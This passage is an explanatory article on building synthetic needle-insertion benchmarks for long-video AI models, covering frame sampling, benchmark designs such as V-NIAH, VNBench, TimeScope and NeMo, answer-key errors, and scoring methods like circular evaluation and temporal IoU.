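# Synthetic needle insertion as ground truth for claims about long videos

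## What a needle test verifies, and why long videos need one

A synthetic needle test measures whether an AI model can find things in a long video. The test builder inserts a known frame, object or clip into the video at a recorded time, asks the model about it, and compares the answer with the record, so nobody has to watch the video to mark the answer. Such tests are needed because a model's claims about a long video are hard to check. If a video model (a language model that takes video as well as text) reports that a red car passes 41 minutes into a two-hour street recording, someone has to find out whether it does.

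If the car is there, a person can confirm the claim in seconds by opening the recording at 41:00. If it isn't, the model may have given the wrong time for a red car that passes at, say, 43:10, or there may be no red car at all. A person can only tell which by watching more of the recording, possibly all two hours, which is a long time to check one claim.

A test builder gets around this by inserting a car into the recording. The original recording is then the *haystack*, and the inserted material is the *needle*. The needle's *depth* is how far into the video it appears, as a share of the total length, so a needle 41 minutes into a 120-minute video has a depth of about 34%. The builder knows the right answer without anyone searching the video, because they put the evidence there. This is *ground truth by construction*. It is exact and takes little work, and a script can produce thousands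 of examples overnight. But it only covers the inserted car, and the person with the street recording wanted to know about a car in the original footage.

### How a video model takes in video

Most video models receive far less than the full recording. Software selects some of the frames, an image encoder turns each one into tokens (the units of input that a language model processes), and the tokens go into the model's context, the limited amount of input it can handle at once. *Long Context Transfer from Language to Vision* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps for LongVA, the model it introduces. The encoder produces 576 features for a frame of 336 by 336 pixels, and averaging over two-by-two blocks reduces these to 144 tokens, so a video of *N* frames takes up 144*N* tokens. The language part of LongVA was trained on contexts of 224,000 tokens, which is enough for 1,555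 frames, or just under 26 minutes of video at one frame per second. The model still worked tolerably at 3,000 frames, or 50 minutes at the same rate. That would include the red car at minute 41 but fall far short of the end of the recording.

Commercial models have larger context windows. According to Google's documentation, Gemini models sample one frame per second by default and use 66 tokens per frame in low resolution and 258 otherwise. With sound and timestamps, this comes to roughly 100 tokens per second of video in low resolution, or 300 in high. The two-hour recording, at 7,200 seconds, therefore needs about 720,000 tokens in low resolution and about 2.2 million in high. Only the low-resolution version fits into a context of a million tokens, so the model that reports a red car has probably worked from low-resolution images, one for each second.

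It has also missed most of the frames. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 216,000 of them in two hours, and the model gets 7,200, or one per second. A car that crosses the view in half a second has about an even chance of falling between two samples, and Google warns that fast action may lose detail at this rate. Many earlier models had a much smaller *frame budget*, the maximum number of frames a model receives for one video. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Video-LLaVA trained on at most 8 frames per video, and LLaMA-VID reached 300 by reducing each frame to two tokens. Eight frames spread evenly over two hours are about a quarter of an hour apart, and even a very capable language model cannot recover a car that passed between them.

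In September 2026 Google added another mode, described in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026), in which the model chooses which parts of a video to load, how densely to sample them, and whether to use frames, sound or the transcript. Google reports up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% better accuracy. *VideoNexus* (2026) found that for 92% of questions, the token counts Gemini reported in this mode were exact multiples of 66, the number of tokens in one low-resolution frame, which suggests that the chosen frames still enter the context as images. But the model may load only ten minutes of a two-hour recording, and a checker who reads "no red car passes" cannot tell from that sentence which ten minutes it loaded.

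### The kinds of claim a checker meets

"A red car passes at 41 minutes" is among the easier claims to check about a long video. Other claims about the same recording require much more watching, and some can't be checked by watching alone.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a person must watch |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A red car passes. | Until one appears; all of it if none does |
| Time | The red car passes at 41 minutes. | A few seconds around that point |
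| Order | The red car passes before the delivery van arrives. | Both moments, and enough to find them |
| Count | Three red cars pass. | All of it |
| Absence | No red car passes. | All of it |
| Cause | The cyclist brakes because the red car turns. | The stretch around both events, and then a judgement |
| Summary of the whole | Traffic stays light throughout. | All of it, and then a judgement |

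Claims about presence, time, order and count are easy to test with needles. *Needle in a Video Haystack* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) inserts subtitles and pictures into videos and uses fixed rules to generate the questions and answers. Its tasks are to retrieve one needle, put four in order, and count how often something appears.

Testing for absence requires a different method, because the builder has to ask about something they left out. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) did this with collections of still images in *Multimodal Needle in a Haystack*. They gave the model the caption of a picture outside the collection, and the right answer was that no picture matched. GPT-4o, the strongest model in their study overall, often claimed a match anyway.

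Needle insertion is poorly suited to testing causal claims and summaries. A spliced-in frame has no cause in the surrounding video. A good summary of a two-hour street recording arguably should leave out a one-second picture of a fruit, so a test that rewards the model for mentioning it would reward a worse summary.

### Where the method came from

The needle test began with text in November 2023, when the developer Gregory Kamradt published code and results for two long-context language models. The code's description, *Needle In A Haystack*, gives three steps: place a random fact in the middle of a long text, ask the model to retrieve it, and repeat this over many depths and text lengths. Kamradt's needle was a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, and his haystack was a set of Paul Graham's essays about startups.

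Kamradt's result slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show a grid of results by fact depth and text length for each model. For GPT-4 he used 15 depths and 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and ran the larger contexts twice. For Claude 2.1 he used 35 of each, up to 200,000 tokens, and had GPT-4 mark the answers. GPT-4 began to fail in long texts when the fact lay between 10% and 50% of the way down. Claude 2.1 got steadily worse as the text grew. The method was attractive because it revealed these patterns, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden, and a person could hardly have produced hundreds of comparable questions by reading.

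Anthropic, the company behind Claude, objected within weeks. Its post *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* reported that the model often replied that the essays gave no definitive answer, and attributed this to how out of place the sandwich sentence was. When Anthropic asked instead about a line Graham had written himself, about selling his company to Yahoo, the model answered correctly wherever the line appeared. Anthropic then made Claude's reply begin with a short phrase announcing the most relevant sentence, and the score on Kamradt's test rose from 27% to 98%. The post also says that the phrase improved results on the Yahoo line to between 90% and 95%, so it is unclear how good they were before. The comparison also involved only one natural sentence and one inserted one. Still, if one phrase can move the score by 71 points, the score cannot be a clean measure of whether the model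 could find the sentence.

Google applied the test to video with Gemini 1.5, released in February 2024. It overlaid the text "The secret is", followed by the secret word, on one frame of a long video and asked the model for the word. Wong (2024), in *The AI detective*, a Google Cloud post, said that Gemini 1.5 Pro retrieved the word from a 10.5-hour video and that its recall stayed above 99.7% in text, video and audio up to a million tokens. At one frame per second, that video has 37,800 frames. Finding one of them is a real achievement for a model whose predecessors could handle only a few dozen.

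Two groups of researchers thought the demonstration proved much less than it seemed to. Wu, Biamby and colleagues (2024) objected in *Visual Haystacks* that it included "only a single test case", with a single needle, and mostly tested whether a model can read text in an image. Wang and colleagues called the evaluation inconclusive because one sample has no statistical weight.

Wong's percentages and the critics' count can probably both be right. A recall of 99.7% can't come from one trial, and Wong writes of "random frames", so Google most likely moved the same kind of needle through many positions and lengths, while the critics counted distinct needles and videos. Testing many positions in one video can show whether the model loses track of the middle. It doesn't show how the model handles a dark video, a busy one, or a needle that isn't English text laid over the picture. Later benchmarks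 addressed this with more videos and with needles that look less out of place. *NeMo* (2025), for instance, uses clips from the same source as the video around them.

### What insertion makes certain, and what it leaves open

A builder who inserts a clip of a red car at 41:00 knows for certain that the test file contains that clip at that time. Nobody needs to watch the file to confirm this, so raters can't disagree about it. But the insertion doesn't establish that the clip reached the model. That depends on how frames are sampled, and a sample of eight frames will usually miss a one-second needle.

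The statement also doesn't establish that 41:00 is the only time a red car passes. The haystack was an ordinary street recording before the builder edited it, so it may already have contained red cars. If one passes at 1:17:00, a model that answers "1:17:00" is correct, but the automatic marking will count it as wrong. If the question is how many red cars pass, the extra car makes the answer key wrong for every model.

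Builders have several defences against this, but none is complete. Zhao and colleagues compared each candidate picture with frames from the haystack using CLIP, a model that scores how alike two images are, and discarded any whose highest similarity exceeded 0.7. This removes the obvious clashes, but it depends on CLIP's scores and on which frames the builder extracted. To stop models from guessing the answer, Zhang and colleagues used some generated images that defy common sense. Such images are also unlikely to have an accidental double in the haystack.

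Wu and colleagues got closest to a guarantee. They asked questions such as whether the image with a truck also contains a dog, and made sure that no other image in the collection had a truck. They could do this because people had already labelled the objects in every image, which is the labour that insertion was supposed to save.

The same gap affects tests of absence. Wang and colleagues made sure that the captioned picture was missing from the collection, but another picture could still fit the caption. If the caption describes a man on a surfboard, a picture of a different man surfing also fits, and a model that picks it is arguably correct.

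A needle test verifies answers about the needles, but not what the model says about the video's *natural content*, meaning what was there before any insertion. A model may find every needle in the street recording and still be wrong about the red car, which the builder knows nothing about. A high score can be evidence that the model is good at this kind of task, but how strong that evidence is depends on how much finding a needle resembles finding a car. Early results disagree on whether inserted or natural content is harder to find. Claude 2.1 did worse on Kamradt's inserted sentence than on Graham's own. Wu and colleagues found the reverse with images, where models that read overlaid text almost perfectly lost up to 40% of their performance when they had to search for natural objects among other pictures. Neither study used video, so they show only that either kind of content can be the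 harder one.

The closest example to the red car is a small demonstration in Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Google staff took a 46-minute video about robotics, with nothing inserted, in which robot arms try to fold a T-shirt in a scene that lasts one second. They asked two models for the shirt's colour and the time of the scene, and sampled three answers from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for which Google had reported recall above 99.7% on inserted needles, named the right colour once and gave times that were all far off. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right colour all three times, gave the exact time once, and was within three seconds on the other two answers. Three answers per model to one question are thin evidence, and naming a colour requires more than reading out a word. But even to mark these six answers, someone had to find the scene in the video and write down its time, 27:29.

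## Choosing a needle and inserting it

A builder who inserts the evidence doesn't have to search for it, but must decide what to insert and how. The crudest option is to put a picture of a fruit between two frames of street traffic. A script can do this thousands of times, but the picture looks nothing like the frames around it. A red car edited into the traffic would look like part of the recording, but adding it takes a person, an image editor and some thought about where a car could be. The benchmarks below run roughly from needles like the fruit to needles like the car. A needle that resembles the rest of the video makes the task more like finding natural content, but it also makes it harder for the builder to be sure that the recorded answer is the only right one.

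### A single frame

Zhang and colleagues built the simplest of these tests, V-NIAH, to measure how many frames LongVA could use. They prepared five questions, each about one picture, and inserted the picture into an hours-long video as a single frame. Then they varied the length of the video, up to 3,000 frames, and the picture's position in it. No question concerns the rest of the video, so any long video can be used. When they compared benchmarks by video length, they listed V-NIAH's length as infinite.

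Each question includes a locating prompt, which describes the frame the question is about. "What colour is the banana?" could refer to any banana in several hours of film, so the full question might read "Find the frame with a banana on a park bench. What colour is the banana?" A person or a model that can search the video can then look for that frame. The pictures came from existing collections of image questions, except for those that defy common sense, which came from an image generator. If the banana is blue, for example, a model that guesses from general knowledge will wrongly answer yellow.

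It matters whether the needle is inserted before or after the video is sampled. If a single frame is inserted into a recording with 30 frames per second and software then samples one frame per second, the needle has a one-in-thirty chance of being kept. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoChat-Flash*, followed the same protocol with 10,000 frames but describe sampling the frames first and then inserting the picture, so the needle always reaches the model. This cleanly tests what a model does with a very long input, but it leaves out the sampling, where a real system may lose a passing car.

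Because the needle is a single frame, it can't test whether a model perceives movement, and inserting only one needle can't test ordering or counting. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that V-NIAH only tests retrieval, and they used a benchmark of natural videos for everything else. The locating prompt also implies that the frame exists, so the test can't show whether a model would report that the frame is missing. With only five needles, V-NIAH has much the same weakness as Google's demonstration, because it tests many positions but few different things to find.

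Li and colleagues add that the model may have trained on pictures and questions similar to those used for the needle. This is more of a concern with pictures from public collections than with freshly generated ones. A model that has seen a picture in training still has to find it among thousands of frames, so familiarity probably helps it more with answering the question than with finding the picture.

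### One-second subtitles, stills and patches

VNBench, by Zhao and colleagues, has more needles and more kinds of question. They took 150 haystacks from three existing video datasets and made nine items from each, one per task, for a total of 1,350. Every needle lasts one second. Subtitles and small pictures go on top of existing frames and don't change the video's length, but each still goes between frames as a static clip and adds a second.

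| Task | Laid over existing frames | Inserted between frames |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: name the needle | A subtitle | A fruit, or a landmark |
| Ordering: put four needles in order | Four subtitles | Four fruits, or four everyday objects |
| Counting: say how often something appears | A repeated subtitle, or picture patches | Several pictures of one kind of object |

Each subtitle reads "The secret word is" followed by one of 26 first names, from Alice to Zach, and resembles the one in Google's demonstration. In the patch task, the most intricate, a script picks one picture and pastes it into four random stretches of the video, one to four times in each, at different places in the frame. The model has to give the total number of times the picture appears, which lies between 4 and 16.

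Because the questions concern only the needles, the builder can use a longer haystack and keep the same question. If the score then drops, the question can't be the reason. To study depth, Zhao and colleagues cut haystacks of different lengths from the same long video and moved one needle through them, so that the subject matter also stayed roughly the same.

A builder who splices in several stills has to update the recorded time of each needle. Every still pushes the rest of the video back by a second, so a needle at 41:00 moves to 41:01 when another goes in at 20:00. One second rarely matters, but three ten-second clips inserted earlier move the needle by half a minute, and a model that gives the right time will look wrong unless the builder has corrected the record.

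The main weakness of VNBench as a long-video test is that its videos are short. The 150 main haystacks last between 10 and 180 seconds, with an average of 57 seconds according to *Video Panels for Long Video Understanding* (Doorenbos, Spurio and Gall, 2025). A one-second needle takes up about a tenth of the shortest haystack, but only one part in 7,200 of a two-hour street recording. An additional set, VNBench-Long, has haystacks of 10 to 30 minutes but covers only retrieval and ordering. Zhao and colleagues mostly report results on it for Gemini 1.5 Pro, because few other models could take in videos of that length. The counting tasks in the table use videos of at most three minutes.

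Some changes of picture affect the results much more than others. Zhao and colleagues replaced the fruits with animals and the secret word with a "private key", kept the positions, and found that the results hardly changed. But Gemini 1.5 Pro put four fruits in the right order in 95% of items, and four objects from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs labelled by people, in only 33%. The animals and the fruits were both easy needles, so swapping them was a weak test of whether the choice of picture matters. A model that can't tell what a picture shows will fail the ordering task however well it keeps track of time. A builder who wants to measure ordering should first check that the model can name each needle when it sees the picture alone.

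Any still picture inserted as a needle is unrelated to the video. Zhao and colleagues accept this, and write that synthetic items can't fully replicate real videos with questions that people have validated.

### Short clips with movement

A still can't show whether someone is opening a door or closing it, so Zhao and colleagues also made VNBench-Act, whose needles are short action clips from the Something-Something V2 dataset. The model has to retrieve, order or count the actions. Scores fell most on ordering, where GPT-4o dropped to 11%. Sampling may explain part of the drop, since GPT-4o received one frame per second, which captures only a few frames of a short action.

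Hugging Face's *TimeScope* (2025) uses clips in much longer videos. Its builders picked clips of 5 to 10 seconds by hand and inserted one or more of them at random positions in a base video, such as a documentary, a lecture or ambient footage, lasting from one minute to eight hours. There are three tasks:

- **Retrieval.** One frame of the clip is enough to answer. An example is what mode of transportation the video shows.
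- **Synthesis.** The builders insert two to four clips with secret words on the screen, and the model has to list the words in order.
- **Fine-grained perception.** The question concerns movement within a clip, for instance how many times a man swings his axe. No single frame contains the answer.

Doorenbos and colleagues describe the data as somewhat larger than this. They count 13 lengths, from one minute to ten hours, and treat the videos of five to ten hours, which average 7 hours and 40 minutes, as a separate set called TimeScope (Long) or LongTimeScope. TimeScope's videos have two frames per second, so a ten-second clip contains about 20 frames, however densely a model samples. That's enough to recognise a man chopping wood, but may be too few to count his strokes if he works fast.

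Hugging Face argues that tests with static needles measure visual search rather than an understanding of what happens over time, and that clips rule out shortcuts such as sparse sampling. This is right for the axe, because a model with one frame from the clip can only guess. For the question about transportation, a longer needle makes sparse sampling easier. Sampling one frame every ten seconds, or 360 for an hour of video, is certain to hit a ten-second clip, while a one-second needle requires 3,600 frames. The question should determine the needle's length, and a builder testing only whether the model can spot something has little reason to make it long.

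### Chains of images

According to Li and colleagues, many models scored above 99% on single-picture tests by early 2025, so these tests can no longer distinguish between good models. Their alternative requires several steps, or hops. They insert a chain of pictures at random positions, each with a text clue to the next. The last picture is the needle. The model is given the starting point and must follow the clues to the needle, then answer a question about it.

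Suppose the chain starts with a picture of a bicycle at minute 90, and its clue describes a kitchen with two cats. The kitchen may be at minute 12, with a clue that leads to a picture at minute 70. A model that processes the video once from start to end reaches the kitchen before it has any sign that the kitchen matters. Li and colleagues also insert several false chains, made in the same way but leading elsewhere. Because of these, a model can't answer just by finding the few pictures that don't belong in the video, and must also determine which of them is the needle.

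All the pictures come from MS-COCO, which already has captions and questions with answers, so the builders could reuse labels people had written years before. Li and colleagues report how often a model finds the needle and how often it both finds the needle and answers the question. Their own model found the needle in 31% of cases on average, although it had answered 99% of single-picture questions over the same 10,000 frames.

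It's less clear that this is what makes long video difficult. Checking whether the cyclist braked because of the red car requires connecting two moments, and the test does measure whether a model can connect distant parts of a long input. But the test uses still pictures and links the moments with sentences, while a street recording has no written pointers from one minute to another. The task arguably has more in common with following cross-references through an encyclopaedia than with following events.

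### Clips from the same source

In every test so far, the needle comes from outside the video. *NeMo* argues that this makes the problem too simple, because a fruit or an unrelated clip differs from the surrounding video in subject or shooting style. Its haystacks are montages of many short clips from the same source, and the needle is one of those clips. The clips come from programmes by the broadcaster Phoenix TV, and the needles last a little over three seconds on average. The model has to state when the needle starts and ends.

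Software does most of the work:

1. It cuts the source video into short clips and stores, for each one, the start and end time, the subtitles and a list of the objects that appear.
2. It selects one clip as the needle, and one prominent object in that clip.
3. GPT-4o writes a question about the scene and another about the object.
4. Software adds other clips from the same source, provided their lists don't include the chosen object.
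5. GPT-4o reviews the questions and discards poor ones.
6. To make longer montages, software adds more clips. To make questions with several needles, it divides the chosen scene into parts and spreads them out.

This produced 31,378 questions. People verified a smaller set of 2,053. The longest montage in that set runs for 68 minutes, but most of the set's questions (1,246) concern montages shorter than two and a half minutes.

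*NeMo* also reports how much labour the method saves, which few of these benchmarks do. Seven annotators took 15.9 hours to make 144 questions by hand, or between six and seven minutes per question. Checking 144 generated questions took 3.5 hours, or about a minute and a half each, which is less than a quarter of the time. The checking was still necessary, because only 82.5% of the generated questions were fine as they stood, compared with 91% of those that people had written.

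The recorded times also needed correction. At a temporal IoU threshold of 0.7, recall against the corrected answers was 87% for the generated answers and 96% for the handmade ones. Temporal IoU is the overlap between two intervals divided by the time they cover together.

This result is striking because the software placed every clip, so the needle's start time is certain. The likely explanation is that other clips also fit some of the questions. A television programme may return to the same presenter at the same desk a dozen times, and an automatic list of objects can easily omit a small one. If the full set contains flawed questions at the same rate as the 144, about 5,500 questions need correcting. A sample that small gives only a rough estimate, but a builder who copies the method should plan for people to check the questions rather than assume the recorded time is always right.

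The clips in a montage share people, places and camera work, but unlike the scenes in a programme, one doesn't lead to the next. The method is therefore no better than splicing a fruit into a video for testing claims about causes.

### Objects edited into existing frames

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cambrian-S*, insert the needle by editing video frames. For their benchmark VSI-SUPER Recall, annotators chose a video tour of an indoor space and picked an unusual object, such as a teddy bear. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to add the object to four different frames, each time in a plausible place, and recorded the places and their order. The researchers then joined the edited video to unedited room tours to make videos of 10, 30, 60, 120 or 240 minutes. The model has to list the places where the object appeared, in the right order. There are 60 videos of each length, with one question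 per video, for a total of 300 questions. The videos have only one frame per second so that a model sampling at that rate can't miss an edited frame.

The advantage is that no foreign frame interrupts the tour. A model has to notice one object among the furniture and connect it with a place, such as the bed or the windowsill. That's much closer to spotting a red car in traffic than to naming a fruit that fills the screen. But this method takes more work, because a person has to make and record four edits for every edited video, and an edit that looks wrong reveals the needle.

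The edits look realistic only within single frames. The annotators edited four separate frames, so the bear can sit on the bed in one frame and be gone a second later, while the camera still points at the bed. All four edits also fall within one room tour, so the evidence occupies only a short part of a four-hour video. The model has to find that part, but it never has to compare something from the first hour with something from the fourth. To put a red car into the street recording convincingly, a builder would have to edit it into every frame as it crosses the view, with the right size and shadow throughout, which none of the benchmarks described here does.

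VSI-SUPER Count, the other half of the benchmark, uses no inserted content. Yang and colleagues joined room tours whose objects had already been labelled in earlier datasets, and added up the object counts. If the first tour has four chairs and the second has six, the joined video has ten. The questions are about natural content but still have known answers, for videos of 10 to 120 minutes. The method depends on someone having already labelled the objects, and the builder has to reconcile different names for the same kind of object across datasets. The sum is also only right if every tour shows a different room, because chairs in a kitchen that appears in two tours would be counted twice.

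### Making sure the haystack has no second needle

All the insertion methods assume that nothing else in the video fits the question. The CLIP filter that Zhao and colleagues use to check this accepts a candidate picture *c* only if its similarity to every extracted haystack frame, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, stays within the threshold:

max over *i* of sim(*c*, *f*ᵢ) ≤ 0.7.

The check is fast, needs no labels and works on any video.

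The filter can miss objects that are already in the haystack. Suppose a script inserts a picture of an apple into a cooking video three times, and the question is how often an apple appears. One shot of the original video also shows an apple in a bowl at the edge of the kitchen table. CLIP compares whole images, and a kitchen is not much like a picture of an apple, so the score may well stay below 0.7. The recorded answer is then three, although the correct answer is four. The filter can also miss an apple that is visible only between two extracted frames. It can miss a peeled half in the cook's hand too, because it compares the haystack with one particular picture and not with apples in general.

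In a multiple-choice test, a builder should also run the check on the wrong options. If the needle is a pear, the options are pear, apple, banana and strawberry, and the kitchen has an apple in it, then two options are correct.

Subtitles are less likely to duplicate something already in the video, since hardly any video contains the words "The secret word is". V-NIAH's locating prompt also reduces this risk, because a sufficiently odd description will fit only one frame. TimeScope's example question asks what mode of transportation the video shows, which has more than one right answer if the original video already shows a car or a train, as many documentaries do. Hugging Face's description mentions no similarity check, though a person picking clips by hand may well avoid the worst clashes.

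The filter has a side effect that is harder to fix. It rejects the needles that look most like the haystack, which makes the recorded answer more likely to be correct but also makes the needle easier to find. Choosing a strange object, as V-NIAH and VSI-SUPER Recall do, involves the same tradeoff. In NeMo the needle does resemble its surroundings, and people had to check the answers. A test builder can adjust the balance but probably can't avoid the tradeoff, because a needle that resembles natural content is more likely to have natural content mistaken for it.

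The builder can still improve the filter by sorting the haystack's frames in order of similarity to the needle and looking at the top twenty, instead of using a fixed threshold. This takes a minute or two per video, but it won't reveal the apple at the edge of the table. For small objects, an object detector that searches every frame for apples works better, and a person then only has to look at what it finds.

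| Method | Needle length | Haystack | Claims tested | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame: V-NIAH, Zhang and colleagues | One frame | Hours-long video, up to 3,000 sampled frames | Presence | Preparing five pictures and questions |
| Subtitles, stills and patches: VNBench, Zhao and colleagues | 1 second | 10 to 180 seconds; 10 to 30 minutes in VNBench-Long | Presence, order, count; no count in VNBench-Long | Collecting pictures and writing rules once |
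| Clips with movement: TimeScope, Hugging Face | 5 to 10 seconds | 1 minute to 8 hours; up to 10 hours with TimeScope (Long) | Presence, order, count within a clip | Picking clips by hand |
| Chain of images: multi-hop test, Li and colleagues | One frame per picture | 10,000 sampled frames | Presence, by way of linked clues | Little new; reuses MS-COCO labels |
| Clips from the same source: *NeMo* | About 3 seconds | 11 seconds to 68 minutes | Time | About 1.5 minutes of checking per question |
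| Edited objects: VSI-SUPER Recall, Yang and colleagues | One frame, four times | 10 to 240 minutes | Order and place | Four edits by hand per edited video |

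## Writing the questions and marking the answers automatically

After inserting the needles, the builder has a log with one line per needle, giving its label, start and end. A script can generate questions from this log. Retrieval questions ask for a label, ordering questions for the labels sorted by start time, counting questions for the number of lines with a certain label, and questions about time for the start and end. In VNBench, Zhao and colleagues use fixed sentences such as "How many dogs appeared in the video?", so a single rule produces all 150 questions for a task, and an error in that rule can spoil all of them.

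### Making the wrong options

Each VNBench question has four options, and a script generates the three wrong ones. For retrieval questions, it draws other labels from the list the needle came from. If the secret word is Carol, the wrong options might be Rachel, Mary and Nick. For ordering questions, it shuffles the correct sequence. For counting questions, it draws numbers from a normal distribution centred on the true count, so if the true count is 10, the wrong options might be 9, 11 and 12.

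Shuffling sometimes produces wrong options that are too easy to rule out. In one of VNBench's sample items, the right order is horse, sofa, bus, chair, and the other three options all start with the chair. A model that recognises the first picture can choose correctly without seeing the rest. The script could avoid this by discarding any set of options in which the first or last needle alone identifies the right answer.

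The counting rule makes the questions hard, because a rough impression of how often something appeared isn't enough to tell 10 from 11. It also tends to put the true count near the middle of the options, which is a clue for anyone who knows the rule. And it hides the size of a mistake, because a model that counted 30 still has to pick one of the four numbers. Asking for the number directly would show the builder how far off the model was.

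### Four ways to mark an answer

VNBench's prompt ends with an instruction to answer with the option's letter, and a script looks for that letter in the reply. This takes little compute and treats every model alike, provided the model follows the format. Two of the models in the study, VideoChatGPT and Video-LLaMA2, tended to reply with the answer itself, so Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as a judge for them. They gave it the question, the right answer and the model's reply, and asked for a 1 if the two answers meant the same and a 0 otherwise. The judge doesn't see the video or need to, because the log supplies the right answer, and comparing "pear" with "the fruit is a pear" is much easier than judging a description of a film.

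Still, wording may influence a judge. Zhang and colleagues suspected this when LongVA did poorly on two benchmarks of natural video that use a GPT model for marking. After some light extra training on preferred answers, LongVA's score for describing videos in detail rose from 3.19 to 3.58, while its score on NExT-QA's multiple-choice questions rose only from 67% to 69%. This doesn't prove that wording influenced the judge, because the training may also have improved the content of the descriptions. A builder can test a judge by marking a hundred of the same replies by hand, which is quick because it only involves comparing short texts.

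A third method is to have the model write a short answer and check whether it exactly matches the correct one. Two of the five V-NIAH questions would suit this method: the colour of a balloon on a bridegroom's head (yellow) and the number of milligrams in a selenium tablet (200). Guessing is harder than with four options, but a script that checks for "yellow" will reject "golden". Numbers avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues inserted random seven-digit numbers in needle tests on text, and *Factorized Context Attention* (Eltahir, Eyad and colleagues, 2026) did the same. A model has almost no chance of guessing such a number. A builder could show one on the screen in a video, though the test would then mostly measure reading.

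V-NIAH puts the video, the question and the right answer through the model in a single pass, rather than having the model write an answer. At each token of the right answer, a script checks whether the model ranked that token above all others, and the answer counts only if it did so every time. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because they found that having the model write was extremely slow and took too much memory. With 200,000 tokens of video, a model of LongVA's size can need up to 100 GB for the intermediate results it stores while writing.

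This method gives the same result as having the model write its most probable reply and comparing the text exactly, because a model that ranks every right token first would also have written those tokens. It is therefore as strict about "golden" as exact comparison is. It also requires the model's scores for every token, which in practice usually means using a model with public weights.

### Asking the same question four times

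A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Zhao and colleagues reduce the effect of luck with *circular evaluation*. They ask each question four times, shuffling the options each time, and count it as right only if all four answers are right. If a model guesses independently each time, its chance of passing is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256.

Their results from 2024 show how much the scoring rule matters. The columns give the overall VNBench score when a question has to be answered correctly once, twice, three times or four times:

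| Model | 1 try | 2 tries | 3 tries | 4 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.5% | 74.5% | 70.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.3% | 71.6% | 67.4% | 64.4% |

Blind guesses explain only part of the drop. If Gemini knew the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guessed the rest, its score with one try would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 79.5% gives a *k* of about 73%. It would still score about 73% if it had to be right on all four tries, but it scored 66.7%. The other six points probably come from questions it half knew. A model that has narrowed the options to two is right half the time on one try, but it gets all four tries right only one time in 16.

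The rule also changes comparisons between tasks. With four tries, Gemini scored 95% for ordering fruits and 33% for everyday objects. With one try, it scored 97% and 72%, a much smaller gap. On the task of counting pasted picture patches, Gemini scored 25% and GPT-4o 29% with one try, which is about what guessing gives, and 7% and 0% with four.

The figure of 1 in 256 assumes independent guesses, but some models tend to repeat the same answer. When LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open model, counted inserted pictures, it chose the same number all four times in 92% of items, and that number was right in only 30% of those cases. Its score of 27% is far above 1 in 256 but close to what a model would get by picking a number at random and repeating it.

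For this reason, Zhao and colleagues suggest also looking at accuracy among the consistent answers. If that accuracy is near 25%, differences between models' scores mean little. Gemini's answers about the order of everyday objects were consistent in only a third of items, but 98% of the consistent ones were right, so its low score on this task comes from inconsistent answers rather than repeated wrong ones.

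Four tries needn't take four times as long. Only the options change, so a system can keep the processed video in memory and reuse it. Eltahir and colleagues measured this for InternVL3.5-2B, a small open model, with 144 frames of video. The model took 3.8 seconds to begin answering the first question about a video and 0.09 seconds to begin answering a later one. If the system can't reuse the processed video, a builder with very long videos may prefer questions with numerical answers, which are hard to get right by luck even when each is asked only once.

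### Keeping track of time

Because each inserted clip delays everything after it by its own length, a needle placed at time *t* in the original video starts in the finished one at

*t* + the total length of all clips inserted before *t*.

The same correction applies to any natural event that someone has already labelled. Inserting the needles from last to first is easiest, because each insertion then leaves the earlier positions unchanged.

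Replacing frames leaves the timestamps of the remaining footage unchanged, so they don't need adjusting, but it destroys the original frames. Eltahir and colleagues replace only one frame, which is a negligible loss. Replacing eight seconds of a street recording could remove the red car.

To answer a question about time, a model also has to know the time of each frame. *NeMo* compares a prompt that shows all the frames and then lists their times with one that puts each time next to its frame. The second prompt raised GPT-4o's score on objects in short montages from 32% to 64% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 35% to 66%. Both prompts contain the same information, so a builder who sees poor scores on time questions should try another prompt before concluding that the model is at fault. Times matter less for questions only about what appeared. In a model that Zhao and colleagues trained, adding times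 raised the ordering score from 12% to 22% but the retrieval score only from 62% to 64%.

*NeMo* has the model reply with a start and an end time, or with several pairs if there are several needles. A script then calculates the temporal IoU of the stated and the true interval:

temporal IoU = overlap ÷ (length of the true interval + length of the stated interval − overlap).

Suppose the needle runs from 600 to 608 seconds and the model answers 604 to 612. The two intervals overlap for 4 seconds, from 604 to 608, and together they cover 12 seconds, from 600 to 612. The temporal IoU is 4/12, or 1/3. The model has found half of the needle, but its answer fails at both thresholds *NeMo* uses, 0.5 and 0.7.

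The thresholds are especially strict for short needles. At a threshold of 0.7, an answer of the right length can start at most 1.4 seconds too early or too late for an eight-second needle. For a needle of 3.3 seconds, about the average in *NeMo*, the limit is 0.6 seconds, yet the models receive at most one frame per second. If a needle lasts from 10.4 to 13.7 seconds, it may appear only in the frames at 11, 12 and 13 seconds. A model that answers "11 to 13" then gets a temporal IoU of 0.61 and fails, although its answer matches the frames it received.

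On objects in short montages, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66% at a threshold of 0.7 and 78% at 0.5. Human experts scored 94% and 96% on a sample of the questions, so the stricter threshold is attainable. Some of the difference may arise because the model sees frames a second apart, while people watch the whole video.

Temporal IoU is also zero whenever the intervals don't overlap, whether the answer is off by a second or an hour. Someone who opens the street recording at the stated time to look for a red car will hardly notice a one-second error, but a one-hour error makes the answer useless. If the answers are meant to lead people to the right place, the builder should also report how many start within, say, ten seconds of the needle.

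### Readable needles, and enough of them

Retrieval, as well as ordering, depends on whether a model can recognise the needle. In VNBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro named 96% of the fruits but only 76% of the landmarks, which include the town church of Thun in Switzerland. It may have missed some of the landmark pictures, or seen them without recognising the places.

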